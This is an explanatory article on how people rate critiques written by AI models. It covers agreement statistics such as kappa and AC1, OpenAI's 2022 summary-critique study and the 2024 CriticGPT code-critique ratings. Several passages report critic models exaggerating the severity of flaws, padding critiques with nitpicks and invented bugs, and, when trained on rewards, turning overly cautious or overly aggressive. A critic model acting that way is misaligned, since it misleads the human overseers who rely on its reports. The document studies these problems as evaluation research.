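# How people rate critiques written by AI models, and the biases in those ratings

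## What a critique rating measures, and how agreement between raters is calculated

A critique is a text that points out one or more flaws in an answer, a paper, a program or an argument. AI models now write critiques of all of these. Companies that build AI models use them to help people check what other models produce, and some scientific conferences and journals have begun to try them in peer review. The quality of a critique is judged mostly by people. A rater reads the critique, usually next to the work it criticises, and scores it. The scores determine which critic (a model that writes critiques) is considered better, and they often influence what the next critic learns to write. It therefore matters whether raters reward accuracy or things that only sometimes go with it, such as length, a large number of complaints or a confident tone.

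### An example critique

Suppose a shop asks its customers for a rating from 1 to 5 and stores a 0 when a customer leaves the question blank. A programmer asks an AI model for a function that averages the ratings and ignores the blanks, and gets this:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    total = 0
    for r in ratings:
        if r > 0:
            total += r
    return total / len(ratings)
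```

A critic then writes a critique with three complaints:

- The function divides by the number of all entries, blanks included, so the average comes out too low.
- The variable name `r` is too short to be informative.
- The loop stops before it reaches the last rating.

The complaint about the division is right, and the flaw is serious. For the entries 5, 5, 0 and 0, the function returns 2.5 when it should return 5. The complaint about the variable name is a nitpick, meaning a correct complaint about something too minor to matter. The complaint about the loop is false, since a Python loop of this kind visits every entry. The critic also missed that if no customer has answered yet, the list is empty, so the function divides by zero and the program crashes.

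A complaint is correct if the flaw it describes is real, and its severity is how much that flaw matters. A critique is comprehensive if it leaves out no clear and severe flaw. This one is not, because it misses the problem with the empty list. Helpfulness, the rater's judgement that a critique is useful, is the loosest of these terms. One rater may find this critique helpful because it would get the division fixed, while another may find it unhelpful because a programmer would waste time looking for a bug in a loop that works. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, relied on judgements of this kind to measure model-written critiques.

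The wording of a question can change what a rating measures. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), scientists rated individual criticisms from reviews of research papers. The correctness question was "Is the main point of the criticism correct and clearly stated?", so a criticism that is true but unclear counts as incorrect. The scientists rated severity, which the study calls significance, only for criticisms they had already marked correct.

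Many rating forms also include an overall rating, one score for the whole critique. Suppose two raters each give a 4 out of 7 to the critique above. One noticed that the loop complaint was false and took points off for it, but gave credit for the division complaint. The other believed all three complaints and took points off because the critique was short. Their scores are identical even though the critique misled one of them, and averaging thousands of such scores will not reveal the difference.

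*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in rating critiques of code at OpenAI. One critique describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while another makes two minor quibbles and no errors. Which is better depends on how much a rater minds each fault. Raters therefore answered separate questions about comprehensiveness, nitpicks and false complaints before giving an overall rating. Separate answers show where a critic is strong or weak, but ranking critics still requires a rule for combining the answers.

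### How people give ratings, and what happens to the ratings

The simplest use of ratings is to compare critics, for instance a new model against an older one or against human reviewers. Ratings can also help choose which critiques to show people. A critic can write many critiques of the same program, and a second model, trained to predict raters' scores, can pick out the most promising. McAleese and colleagues searched over 28 samples for each program in this way, using a selection formula that also favored critiques that commented on more passages of code. The predicted scores can also be used to train the critic to write what raters score highly. Raters' biases matter more in training, because a critic trained on the scores of raters who favor long critiques learns to write at length, while in a comparison of two critics the same bias distorts only that result.

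Scales are one of the two main formats for rating critiques. Each critique or complaint gets its own mark, which may be a yes or no, one of three levels, or a number from 1 to 7. Scales are simple, but people use them differently, so a strict rater's 4 may mean the same as a generous rater's 6. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) points out that two raters' scores can correlate perfectly even when one rater always scores higher than the other.

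Side-by-side comparison avoids this problem. The rater sees several critiques of the same work and ranks them, so each score matters only relative to that rater's other scores. A study can also combine the two formats. Contractors in the OpenAI study saw four critiques at once and scored each from 1 to 7. The researchers then compared the scores within each set of four, because ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across comparisons.

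Comparisons yield win rates, which researchers often turn into Elo scores, a system familiar from chess. If critics A and B have Elo scores R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that a rater prefers A's critique is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A 100-point lead therefore means winning about 64% of comparisons. However, comparisons don't measure absolute quality, so the best of four bad critiques still wins.

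### Precision and recall

Where someone can check individual complaints, two simple fractions describe a critique better than a single score does:

- Precision is the number of correct complaints divided by the number of all complaints.
- Recall is the number of known flaws that the critique mentions divided by the number of all known flaws.

In the shop example, two of the three complaints are correct, so precision is 2/3. The critique mentions one of the two severe flaws, so recall is 1/2 if those are the only known flaws. McAleese and colleagues group nitpicks with false complaints when they discuss precision. Counted this way, the critique's precision drops to 1/3, because one of its correct complaints is a nitpick.

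*The Critique of Critique* (2024) automates the same idea. A language model labels each small statement in a critique as factual or not, and precision is the share labeled factual. The model then checks how many statements from a reference critique also follow from the new one, and that share is recall. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.57 for the shop critique if its nitpick is counted as correct. Like an overall rating, F1 doesn't show which of its two parts is low.

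The accuracy of a recall score depends on how complete the list of known flaws is. Few real programs or papers come with a complete list, and a critique gets no credit for finding a real flaw that isn't on it. Several studies therefore use reference flaws, which researchers know in advance because somebody planted or documented them.

A critic can also raise its recall by writing a longer critique. If the shop critic added twenty more guesses, one of them might well identify the empty list, but precision would collapse. A rater who checks every guess will notice this, but one who is in a hurry and looks mainly at how much the critique covers may score the longer version higher.

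### Percent agreement, kappa and AC1

Before relying on ratings, researchers usually have two people rate some of the same material and calculate how often the two agree. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 complaints. Both say "correct" on 84 and both say "incorrect" on 2. On 7 complaints only the first rater says "correct", and on another 7 only the second does. Percent agreement is the share of complaints on which they give the same verdict. In this example it is (84 + 2)/100, or 86%.

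Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because each rater said "correct" to 91 of the 100 complaints. Two people who nearly always say "correct" will nearly always agree, even if neither reads the complaints. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of a label that fits 95% of items. Two raters who each assign that label to a random 95% of items would be expected to agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. Chance agreement also depends on the number of possible answers. Two people picking at random agree half the time on a yes-or-no question but only a third of the time on a question with three levels, so percent agreement on correctness and on severity may not be comparable.

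Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for chance:

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if the two raters judged independently but kept their own shares of "correct" and "incorrect" ratings. The numerator is how far the observed agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example, P_e is 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.836, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836), or about 0.15.

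Gwet's AC1, a measure from the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form with a different chance term:

AC1 = (P_o − P_γ) / (1 − P_γ), where P_γ = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the two raters' average share of "correct". Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, explain that Gwet supposed raters are sure about some items and guess at random on the rest, and that guessing leads to agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximated it by 4π(1 − π), which equals 1 when verdicts divide evenly and shrinks towards 0 as they become more uneven. The chance term is half of that, or 2π(1 − π). In the example it is 2 × 0.91 × 0.09, or about 0.164, and AC1 is (0.86 − 0.164)/(1 − 0.164), or about 0.83.

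The same 100 pairs of verdicts therefore give 0.15 or 0.83. For comparison, the table also includes a balanced case, in which each rater calls half the complaints correct, and a case in which the raters' verdicts are unrelated.

| Case | Both "correct" | Both "incorrect" | Split | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct complaints | 84 | 2 | 7 and 7 | 86% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
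| Balanced | 43 | 43 | 7 and 7 | 86% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Unrelated verdicts, 91% "correct" each | 82.8 | 0.8 | 8.2 and 8.2 | 84% | 0 | 0.80 |

Statisticians disagree about which coefficient to trust when one verdict is much more common than the others. Many regard a low kappa alongside high percent agreement as a paradox and prefer AC1 because it is more stable. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, compared the two coefficients using pairs of raters who diagnosed personality disorders. For one disorder, the pairs agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, with a lowest kappa of 0.565 and a lowest AC1 of 0.757. The researchers thought AC1 was more in line with the percentages.

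Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that AC1 is flawed because it stays close to the percentages. When two raters have the same share of "correct" verdicts, AC1's chance term is the expected rate of *disagreement*. For a fixed percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as verdicts become more lopsided, even though agreement by luck also becomes more likely. In the bottom row of the table, AC1 is 0.80 for verdicts that are unrelated. In Vach and Gerke's own example, two raters each give a positive verdict 90% of the time and agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible with those shares. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

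Their objection is especially strong for critiques, because the rare verdict is often the one that matters. In the lopsided example, at least one rater called 16 of the complaints incorrect, and the other agreed on only 2 of them. Researchers could not confidently identify the false complaints from such ratings, and kappa reflects this problem, unlike AC1. But kappa then depends on very few complaints. If each rater changed one verdict, so that both called 4 complaints incorrect and they disagreed on 12 others, 6 in each direction, kappa would rise from 0.15 to 0.33, while AC1 would rise only from 0.83 to 0.85. James recommends reporting confidence intervals with agreement figures, which would show this fragility.

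Verbal labels make agreement figures even harder to interpret. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch calls kappa values up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch devised these cut-offs for kappa and acknowledged that they were arbitrary. Researchers often apply them to AC1 too, although Vach and Gerke advise against it. The two raters in the example would then have "slight" or "almost perfect" agreement depending on the formula. An agreement figure means little unless it is reported with the share of complaints that raters called correct or, better still, the full count of verdicts.

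### Agreement and accuracy

Raters can have a perfect kappa and still be wrong. Suppose two raters judge 100 complaints, 50 worded confidently and 50 hesitantly, and half of each group identify a real flaw. If both raters accept every confident complaint and reject every hesitant one, they agree on all 100, so kappa and AC1 are both 1. Yet each rater is right only 50 times, no better than a coin toss. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers may "share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

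Disagreement limits how accurate two raters can be on average, at least when each complaint is simply true or false. In the lopsided example, exactly one rater is right about each of the 14 complaints they disagree on, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 93%. It could be as low as 7% if both were wrong about the other 86.

James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while amplifying a shared bias, and that tight deadlines can inflate agreement by pushing raters towards superficial judgements. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that raters were careless. Two competent programmers can disagree about how much the crash on an empty list matters, and testing the code won't settle the disagreement.

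Ratings of correctness can often be tested against a known answer, such as a planted bug or a proof that somebody has checked. Without a known answer, it is hard to tell whether raters agree because they share knowledge or because they share a preference. Collecting more ratings does not help, because averaging tends to cancel out independent mistakes but not a shared bias. McAleese and colleagues raise a related worry about people who judge AI answers with a critic's help. The critic may remove some of their biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which could make the models trained on their judgements worse.

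## Yes-or-no helpfulness ratings of summary critiques at OpenAI, 2022

The simplest way to rate a critique is to mark it helpful or unhelpful. OpenAI's contractors did this about 47,000 times for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. The study's models are long out of date, but the researchers published the ratings and random samples of the critiques, so readers can still see what the raters approved of.

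### The rating form

The critiques were about short summaries. A contractor read a passage, usually a short story, a Wikipedia article or a news article, and wrote questions about it, such as "Summarize the story's setting." A model wrote an answer of up to a paragraph. A critic model, trained to imitate critiques written by contractors, then pointed out something wrong with the answer.

A rater saw the passage, the answer and between 8 and 16 model-written critiques, and marked each critique as helpful if it pointed out a legitimate shortcoming, or not helpful if it didn't. If none was helpful, the rater had to say whether a helpful critique was possible. If at least one was helpful, the rater had to say whether they had a substantively different and better critique of their own. Most of the model's critiques contain a single complaint, because the contractors who wrote the example critiques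 had instructions to raise one issue at a time.

A plain yes can't separate a trivial complaint from a devastating one, so the researchers sometimes asked for more. Raters could mark a critique as "clearly helpful", meaning that it was unambiguously helpful and not a nitpick. They could also rate the flaw's severity as minor, medium, major or critical. The researchers intended each level to be about twice as severe as the one below, which makes one critical flaw as bad as eight minor ones. Finally, raters could sort the flaw into one of four categories:

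- Coverage: the summary leaves out relevant information.
- Accuracy: the summary gets something wrong.
- Coherence: the summary is confusing, badly written or nonsensical.
- Other: anything else.

To monitor consistency, the researchers generally gave 5% of tasks to ten raters each. When raters ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed about 75% of the time, which is equivalent to a kappa of 0.5 if ties are ignored. This doesn't measure how often two raters gave the same critique the same yes-or-no rating.

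Raters agreed no more often about critiques than about summaries. This weakens the case for the project, because using critiques to help people judge answers makes most sense if critiques are easier to judge than answers.

### Ratings of people, baseline models and larger critics

The researchers compared their best critique-writing model with people and with models trained in the style of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that followed instructions but had no special training in writing critiques. All of them critiqued answers in which people had already found a flaw. Raters found the best model's critiques helpful more often than those of the InstructGPT-style models, but significantly less often than those written by people.

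The researchers also had five models of different capability criticise their own answers, and raters found the larger models' critiques helpful more often. This happened even though raters found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' answers, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models' answers.

The trend could come from larger models writing more persuasively. The researchers also trained critics on artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers and alphabetizing words, where a program can decide whether a complaint is correct. These tasks provide a partial check, and larger models generally did better on them too, although the pattern was less consistent. The researchers said they had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

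A higher rating doesn't guarantee that a critique will be more useful. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), an AI judge scored critiques for qualities such as validity, specificity and importance without seeing how a model revised its answer in response. Larger critics got higher scores, but the revised answers improved little on average. Using a larger model to do the revising made much more difference. A human rater who marks a critique helpful is also predicting its usefulness without seeing the result.

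### What a yes or a no leaves out

A critique could be rated helpful just for correcting a spelling mistake, as one published sample shows. The question was why Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, had called for a more limited view of human rights, and the model's answer described property rights and religious freedom as "foremost principals". All five critiques of the answer were about that spelling. The rater marked the three that said to change the word to "principles" as helpful, and the two that said to add an "l" or an "a" as unhelpful.

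The three corrections are valid, so the rater made no mistake, but the critic received three yeses out of five without mentioning the content of the answer. In another sample, the answer wrongly claimed that Los Angeles was using a Navy ship to move people away from coronavirus hotspots. The critique that pointed out this error received one yes, the same as each spelling correction.

OpenAI later took a stricter view of such corrections. In 2025 its engineers described an automated code reviewer that they had designed to make only comments worth a programmer's time. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the reviewer should maximize

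P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

C_saved is how much a correct comment saves, C_verification is the effort of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the damage an incorrect comment does. A spelling correction is almost certain to be correct, but if it saves less than the few seconds it takes to read, its value is negative. The engineers give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. Raters using the 2022 form would give such a correction a yes, or at best withhold the "clearly helpful" mark.

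A "no" rating is also ambiguous. One answer described Noël Oakeshott's family. The objection in four critiques was that it didn't name her children, and the rater marked all four helpful. The objection in another was that it omitted her father's opposition to her marriage, and the rater marked that critique unhelpful. The label doesn't show whether the rater thought this objection was untrue, irrelevant or too minor.

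Some labels are hard to explain. For an answer about a story set in a world with an eighth day, the rater accepted "The answer could mention the Transitioners" but rejected "The answer should mention the Transitioners." Perhaps the rater thought the detail was optional, was tired of reading the same point, or made a mistake. Training on these labels treats the first sentence as a good critique and the second as a bad one.

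### The planted-flaw check

The study's main experiment tested whether critiques help people find flaws. Raters read a question and a summary and wrote down every complaint they could think of. Half of them also saw up to eight model-written critiques, sorted by a score that predicted how likely a rater was to call each one helpful. These raters could adopt a critique as their own and edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. Raters with this help reported about 50% more complaints than those without it.

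The extra complaints might have been false, since a rater who sees eight critiques may accept some that are wrong. To test this, the researchers used summaries that contractors had written to be misleading. Each contractor had planted a flaw meant to be severe but hard to spot, and had recorded it. The contractor then checked whether other raters had found the flaw and judged whether those raters' other complaints were valid.

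| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of complaints judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Complaints both valid and novel, per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The margins are one standard error. The 18-point gain in finding the planted flaw is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true gain could be much smaller or larger. The gain in complaints that were both valid and novel could easily be due to chance.

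The share of valid complaints barely changed when raters saw critiques, which is good evidence that they weren't accepting critiques blindly. But they made more complaints overall, so the number of invalid ones also rose. Based on the figures, raters reported about 0.23 invalid complaints per summary on their own and about 0.39 with critiques, an increase of roughly 70%. Whether the extra valid complaints are worth the extra invalid ones depends on how much harm a false complaint does, which the yes-or-no labels don't measure.

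In the Alignment Forum post *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws* (OpenAI's announcement has almost the same title), a former colleague of the researchers called this the cleanest evaluation in the study. The colleague was less satisfied with how the study controlled for time, and described the work as a promising sign but not yet a convincing demonstration.

The low score without critiques is partly due to the instructions, which told raters to read only as much of the long passages as they needed. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that people understand summarization quite well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Critiques may have helped mainly by pointing people to parts of the text they had skipped, and it isn't clear that they would help as much with work people can't follow even after reading all of it.

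Even when the planted flaw is known, people can disagree about how severe it is. In one sample, the passage credited a ministry in Azerbaijan with preventing offenses by police and ministry staff, and the contractor changed "police" to "judges". The contractor rated this flaw minor. A rater who found it with the help of a model's critique rated it major, which is four times as severe if each level really is twice as severe as the one below it. In another sample, the misleading summary claimed that soldiers had taken a girl's mother when they had taken her father. A rater with critiques caught the error and rated it critical, but gave the summary 7 out of 7, the score for a perfect answer. The 7 was presumably a mistake, but it would still count in the averages.

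Across all the summaries, critiques increased the number of complaints at every severity level, especially minor ones. Most of the model's critiques were about coverage, and complaints about missing information also rose the most. This is partly because a one-paragraph summary of a long text always leaves something out, so a critic can nearly always name a missing detail.

### Lower ratings with more complaints

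In an earlier trial, the researchers varied how many critiques raters saw:

| Critiques shown | Complaints reported per answer | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.26 |

Raters who saw eight critiques of an answer reported 77% more flaws than raters who saw none, in the same amount of time. The number of flaws people report therefore depends heavily on how many the critic suggests. This doesn't prove that the raters were careless, because checking a suggested flaw is quicker than finding one.

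In the main experiment, raters also scored each answer from 1 to 7. For ordinary model-written answers, raters without critiques reported a complaint about 54% of the answers and gave an average score of 5.6. Raters with critiques reported a complaint about 78% and gave an average score of 4.9. The researchers inferred that the extra complaints affected how raters judged quality. The critiques may have revealed real flaws, but a list of complaints may also make any answer look worse.

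The scoring rules explain much of the drop. When the researchers collected critiques, anyone who gave a score below 7 had to report at least one complaint, and an answer without complaints automatically got a 7. The published samples from the main experiment follow the same pattern. If the rule held throughout, then based on the averages, answers with at least one complaint scored about 4.4 without critiques and about 4.3 with them. Nearly all of the drop would come from answers that lost a perfect score because the rater now had a complaint to report.

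Some of these answers deserved their lower ratings. One summary, written by a person, said that two characters worked at a court, but they worked at a golf course. A rater without critiques gave it 7, and a rater who adopted the model's correction gave it 5. Another answer, written by a model, listed the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. A rater without critiques also gave it 7, but a different rater gave it 5 because it didn't mention that the Treasury is the government's finance department, which the question hadn't asked about. That was the rater's only complaint, and the rater called it medium.

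Critiques didn't always lower the score. In one case, a model gave a blank answer to a question about forbidden things, although the article discussed several. A rater who saw no critiques called this a critical flaw and scored the answer 2. A rater who saw critiques adopted a complaint about one missing detail, called it a medium flaw and scored the answer 5. The two raters may have had different standards, but the narrow complaint may also have distracted the second rater from the obvious problem.

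A later experiment at Google DeepMind shows that wrong assistance can mislead raters, though they were rating AI-written sentences rather than critiques. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether the sentences were accurate, concentrating on cases where an AI fact-checker was unsure. When the fact-checker was wrong, people who saw its verdict and reasoning did significantly worse than people without help. People who saw only its search results and quoted evidence did not, scoring 64.0% compared with 61.5% without help. When the fact-checker was right, they did better than people without help, scoring 79.3% compared with 71.3%.

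OpenAI's raters saw finished complaints with predicted helpfulness scores, which are closer to a verdict than to raw evidence. Adding quotations from the passage saved raters a little under a minute but had no effect on the number of complaints they reported.

The most direct test of helpfulness would be whether critiques make people's judgements of answers more accurate. The researchers tried this early on. They asked raters to compare answers and treated the combined judgement of five people without critiques as the truth. Critiques written by people significantly improved a single rater's accuracy, but model-written critiques improved it only slightly, within the noise. The researchers dropped the experiment because it needed too much labor.

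The drop from 5.6 to 4.9 is therefore weak evidence that raters judged the answers more accurately. The planted-flaw check suggests that most of the extra complaints were valid, but many were probably too minor to justify the lower scores. Giving some raters eight critiques known to be false or trivial would have helped separate the two effects, because any drop in the scores they gave could not be due to serious flaws revealed by the critiques.

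### Choosing critiques by predicted helpfulness

The researchers trained their models to predict the yes-or-no labels and used the predicted chance of a yes as the helpfulness score. If a high score indicates a serious flaw, the score should help tell good answers from bad ones.

The OpenAI researchers tested this on pairs of answers to the same question, one honest and one deliberately misleading. The largest model wrote several critiques of each answer, and the researchers used the highest helpfulness score among them to measure how bad the answer was. They presumed that the answer with the lower score was the honest one. For comparison, the same model, trained on human labels, judged each answer directly by predicting whether people would find any flaw in it.

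Generating more critiques made the first method more accurate, but it never matched the direct judgement and seemed to level off below it. The researchers suspected that the helpfulness score favored nitpicks over severe flaws. Yes-or-no labels would naturally produce this bias, because the score measures how confident the model is that a critique would be rated helpful, not how much the flaw matters.

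For example, in the story about the girl whose father was taken by soldiers, the honest summary correctly said that soldiers came for him. A critique saying it should also mention her running upstairs to get his gloves got a helpfulness score of 0.77. The critique that caught the misleading summary's false claim about her mother scored 0.74. If these were the highest scores for the two summaries, the method would pick the misleading one as honest.

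The same score was more useful for improving answers. Models tended to revise their answers better when researchers gave them the critique with the highest helpfulness score out of several, although the results were noisy. This makes sense because adding the detail about the gloves would improve the honest summary a little, even though leaving it out hardly makes the summary bad. McAleese and colleagues later asked about nitpicks separately when collecting ratings of code critiques, which at least let them measure this difference.

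Some recent work judges a critique by its effect on the revised answer instead of asking a rater for a yes or no. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a larger model's answers and kept a critique for training only if the larger model's revised answer was correct. A revision can be correct even if the critique is vague or irrelevant, so they also required each critique to pass a check for relevance and usefulness. This approach needs tasks with known answers, which summarisation tasks don't have.

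Rewarding critics when the revised answer is correct can still produce poor judges. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics this way on math problems. Depending on the exact reward, the critics became either too cautious, leaving wrong answers unchanged, or too aggressive, causing changes to correct ones. In each case they got better at recognizing one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at recognizing the other. The researchers got better results by first rewarding critics for judging the original answer correctly, and only then for helping to improve it.

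## Seven-point ratings of code critiques: CriticGPT, 2024

Two years after the summary study, OpenAI replaced the single yes-or-no question with six questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Contractors used them to rate critiques of ChatGPT's Python code. McAleese and colleagues used the ratings to train and test CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4.

CriticGPT is now a historical system. It reviewed short pieces of code without access to the rest of a project, and Trębacz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it wasn't suitable for deployment. The ratings of its critiques are still informative because contractors answered separate questions about bugs caught and false complaints.

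### Where the bugs came from

Most of the training data came from code with planted bugs. A contractor took an answer from ChatGPT, edited it to introduce a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had just caught it in code review. In the researchers' illustration, a function is supposed to make a list of n separate lists:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changes the second line to `return [[]] * n`. The result looks the same when printed, but it contains the same list n times, so adding an item to one adds it to all.

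Contractors could also test their bugs on a critic, and were supposed to keep a bug only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

The researchers planted bugs because style affects which critique people prefer, and because contractors may struggle to check an obscure claim or notice what a critique leaves out. Many ordinary answers also have no severe flaw to find. A planted bug with a written description gives the rater something definite to look for.

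The researchers also tested critics on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. They chose answers that a contractor had earlier given a low score, citing a clear problem. These detected bugs were more natural than planted ones, but less severe on average and easier to find, since somebody had already found each one.

For comparison, contractors wrote critiques of the same code. They reported a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. The researchers consider them representative of the people who rated answers for ChatGPT's training, but not of the best human reviewers.

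### The six questions

A rater saw the code, the description of the known bug and four critiques side by side, with no indication of who or what had written each one. The rater then answered these questions about every critique:

| Question | A score of 1 | A score of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the known bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missed problems | Mentioned all problems |
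| Does it have at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it have at least one fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it relative to the others? | The worst | The best |

For every question except the last, a 4 meant "I'm unsure".

Suppose a critique of `n_lists` only complains that the function's name isn't very descriptive. It would get a 1 for the known bug, a 1 for severe problems and a 7 for nitpicks, but also a 1 for fake problems and probably a 7 for conciseness. A critique that explained the shared list and then added a false claim about speed would get nearly the opposite scores. For the overall rating, contractors were told to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoid nitpicks, and they could also consider style and general usefulness.

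The first four questions are in effect yes-or-no questions, and the seven points measure how sure the rater is, so a critique with one fake problem and a critique with five can both get a 7. None of the questions covers exaggeration, a known fault of CriticGPT. In one published sample, a function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`, and it checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT correctly warned that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It then complained that opening files in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities, although the task hadn't asked for any other mode. The researchers noted that the critic had overstated the severity of its other complaints. A rater could call the complaint about read-only mode a nitpick, a fake problem or both.

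Contractors also had to write a rationale for their scores. A more experienced contractor reviewed a random selection of tasks, covering 14% of the median rater's work. These checks can catch careless or confused rating, but not a bias that raters and reviewers share.

### From scores to Elo

The researchers compared the four critiques in six pairs. For each question, they counted the critique with the better score in a pair as the winner, and a tie as half a win for each. The size of the difference had no effect, so on the question about severe problems, a 2 beat a 1 just as a 7 did, even if the 2 only meant that the rater was a little less certain the critique had missed something.

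The researchers then fitted Elo scores to the wins and losses. Turning the Elo formula around gives the difference in scores that corresponds to a win rate p:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

On detected bugs, CriticGPT's critiques won 62.8% of comparisons with human critiques on the overall rating. The gap is therefore 400 × log10(0.628/0.372), or about 91 points. The study reports two other win rates for the same kind of code:

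| Comparison on detected bugs | Win rate | 69% interval | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% | 91 |
| People with CriticGPT against people alone | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% | 73 |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% | 90 |

A 69% interval is about half as wide as the usual 95% interval. The 95% interval for CriticGPT against people would run from roughly 58% to 67%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 62.8% figure counts each tie as half a win, so raters may have preferred CriticGPT's critique less often than that. For example, they could have preferred it in 50% of cases, rated the two critiques equally in 25.6% and preferred the human critique in 24.4%.

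Raters' preference was much stronger on planted bugs, where they favored model-written critiques over human ones more than 80% of the time, a gap of over 240 points.

### Agreement with and without a known bug

The researchers measured agreement on individual questions with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also handles more than two raters and ordered scales. They published the results as a bar chart without exact values. On code with planted bugs, agreement was clearly highest on whether a critique had caught the known bug, and lower on comprehensiveness, nitpicks and fake problems.

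This is to be expected, given the work each question requires. A rater only has to compare a critique with the description of the known bug to decide whether the critique mentions it. Deciding whether the critique contains a fake problem requires checking every complaint against the code, and deciding whether it is comprehensive requires knowing about every severe flaw in the program.

Contractors often disagreed on the overall rating, especially for ordinary ChatGPT code with a low rating and no description of a known bug. They agreed considerably more often about code with planted bugs, where they had a description of the bug. To measure agreement, the researchers took pairs of critiques that the same two people had rated and counted how often both preferred the same one. They broke ties at random, so raters who guessed would agree half the time.

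The description of the bug probably helped raters agree, but the planted bugs were also more severe, which made critiques that caught them easier to tell from critiques that missed them. Showing the description to only some raters of the same critiques would have isolated its effect. Even then, raters who saw it might agree more only because they looked for the known bug and ignored the rest of the critique.

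The researchers also trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted and detected bugs, although the ratings in this test came from GPT-4 instead of people. The researchers suspected that disagreements among raters had made the reward model, which learns to predict the overall rating, less accurate. Having less training data is another possible cause. The published token counts imply about 7,300 answers with planted bugs and 5,700 without, so leaving out the planted bugs may have removed more than half of the training answers.

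During training, the contractor who had planted a bug also rated four critiques of that code, one of which was the contractor's own description of the bug, called the "gold critique". Contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally said that a model's critique was more helpful or comprehensive. This bias was in the ratings that CriticGPT learned from, but it didn't directly affect the win rates, because the researchers didn't let anyone rate their own critiques when they compared CriticGPT with people.

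### More complaints, more bugs and more false complaints

Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and false complaints. Models that caught real bugs more often also invented bugs more often.

In the training data for planted bugs, model-written critiques averaged about 310 tokens (words or pieces of words) and human ones about 126. These figures exaggerate the difference in length between critiques by models and by human reviewers, because the human texts are almost certainly notes about a planted bug by someone who knew where it was, not full reviews. The totals work out to about one human text and three model critiques per answer, which matches the set-up with a gold critique.

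Full human reviews were also short. Contractors without help from a model made fewer comments, and the researchers considered this the main reason they caught fewer planted bugs. They ranked gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, as the second reason and the difficulty of the bugs as the third.

Human critiques were much less likely than either model's to contain nitpicks or fake problems, and CriticGPT's were less likely to than ChatGPT's. But the question was whether a critique had at least one, which puts longer critiques at a disadvantage. If 10% of every critic's complaints were false, independently of each other, a critique with one complaint would contain a false one 10% of the time, and a critique with four would contain at least one 34% of the time. Individual complaints in the human critiques may have been more accurate, but these rates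 don't establish that.

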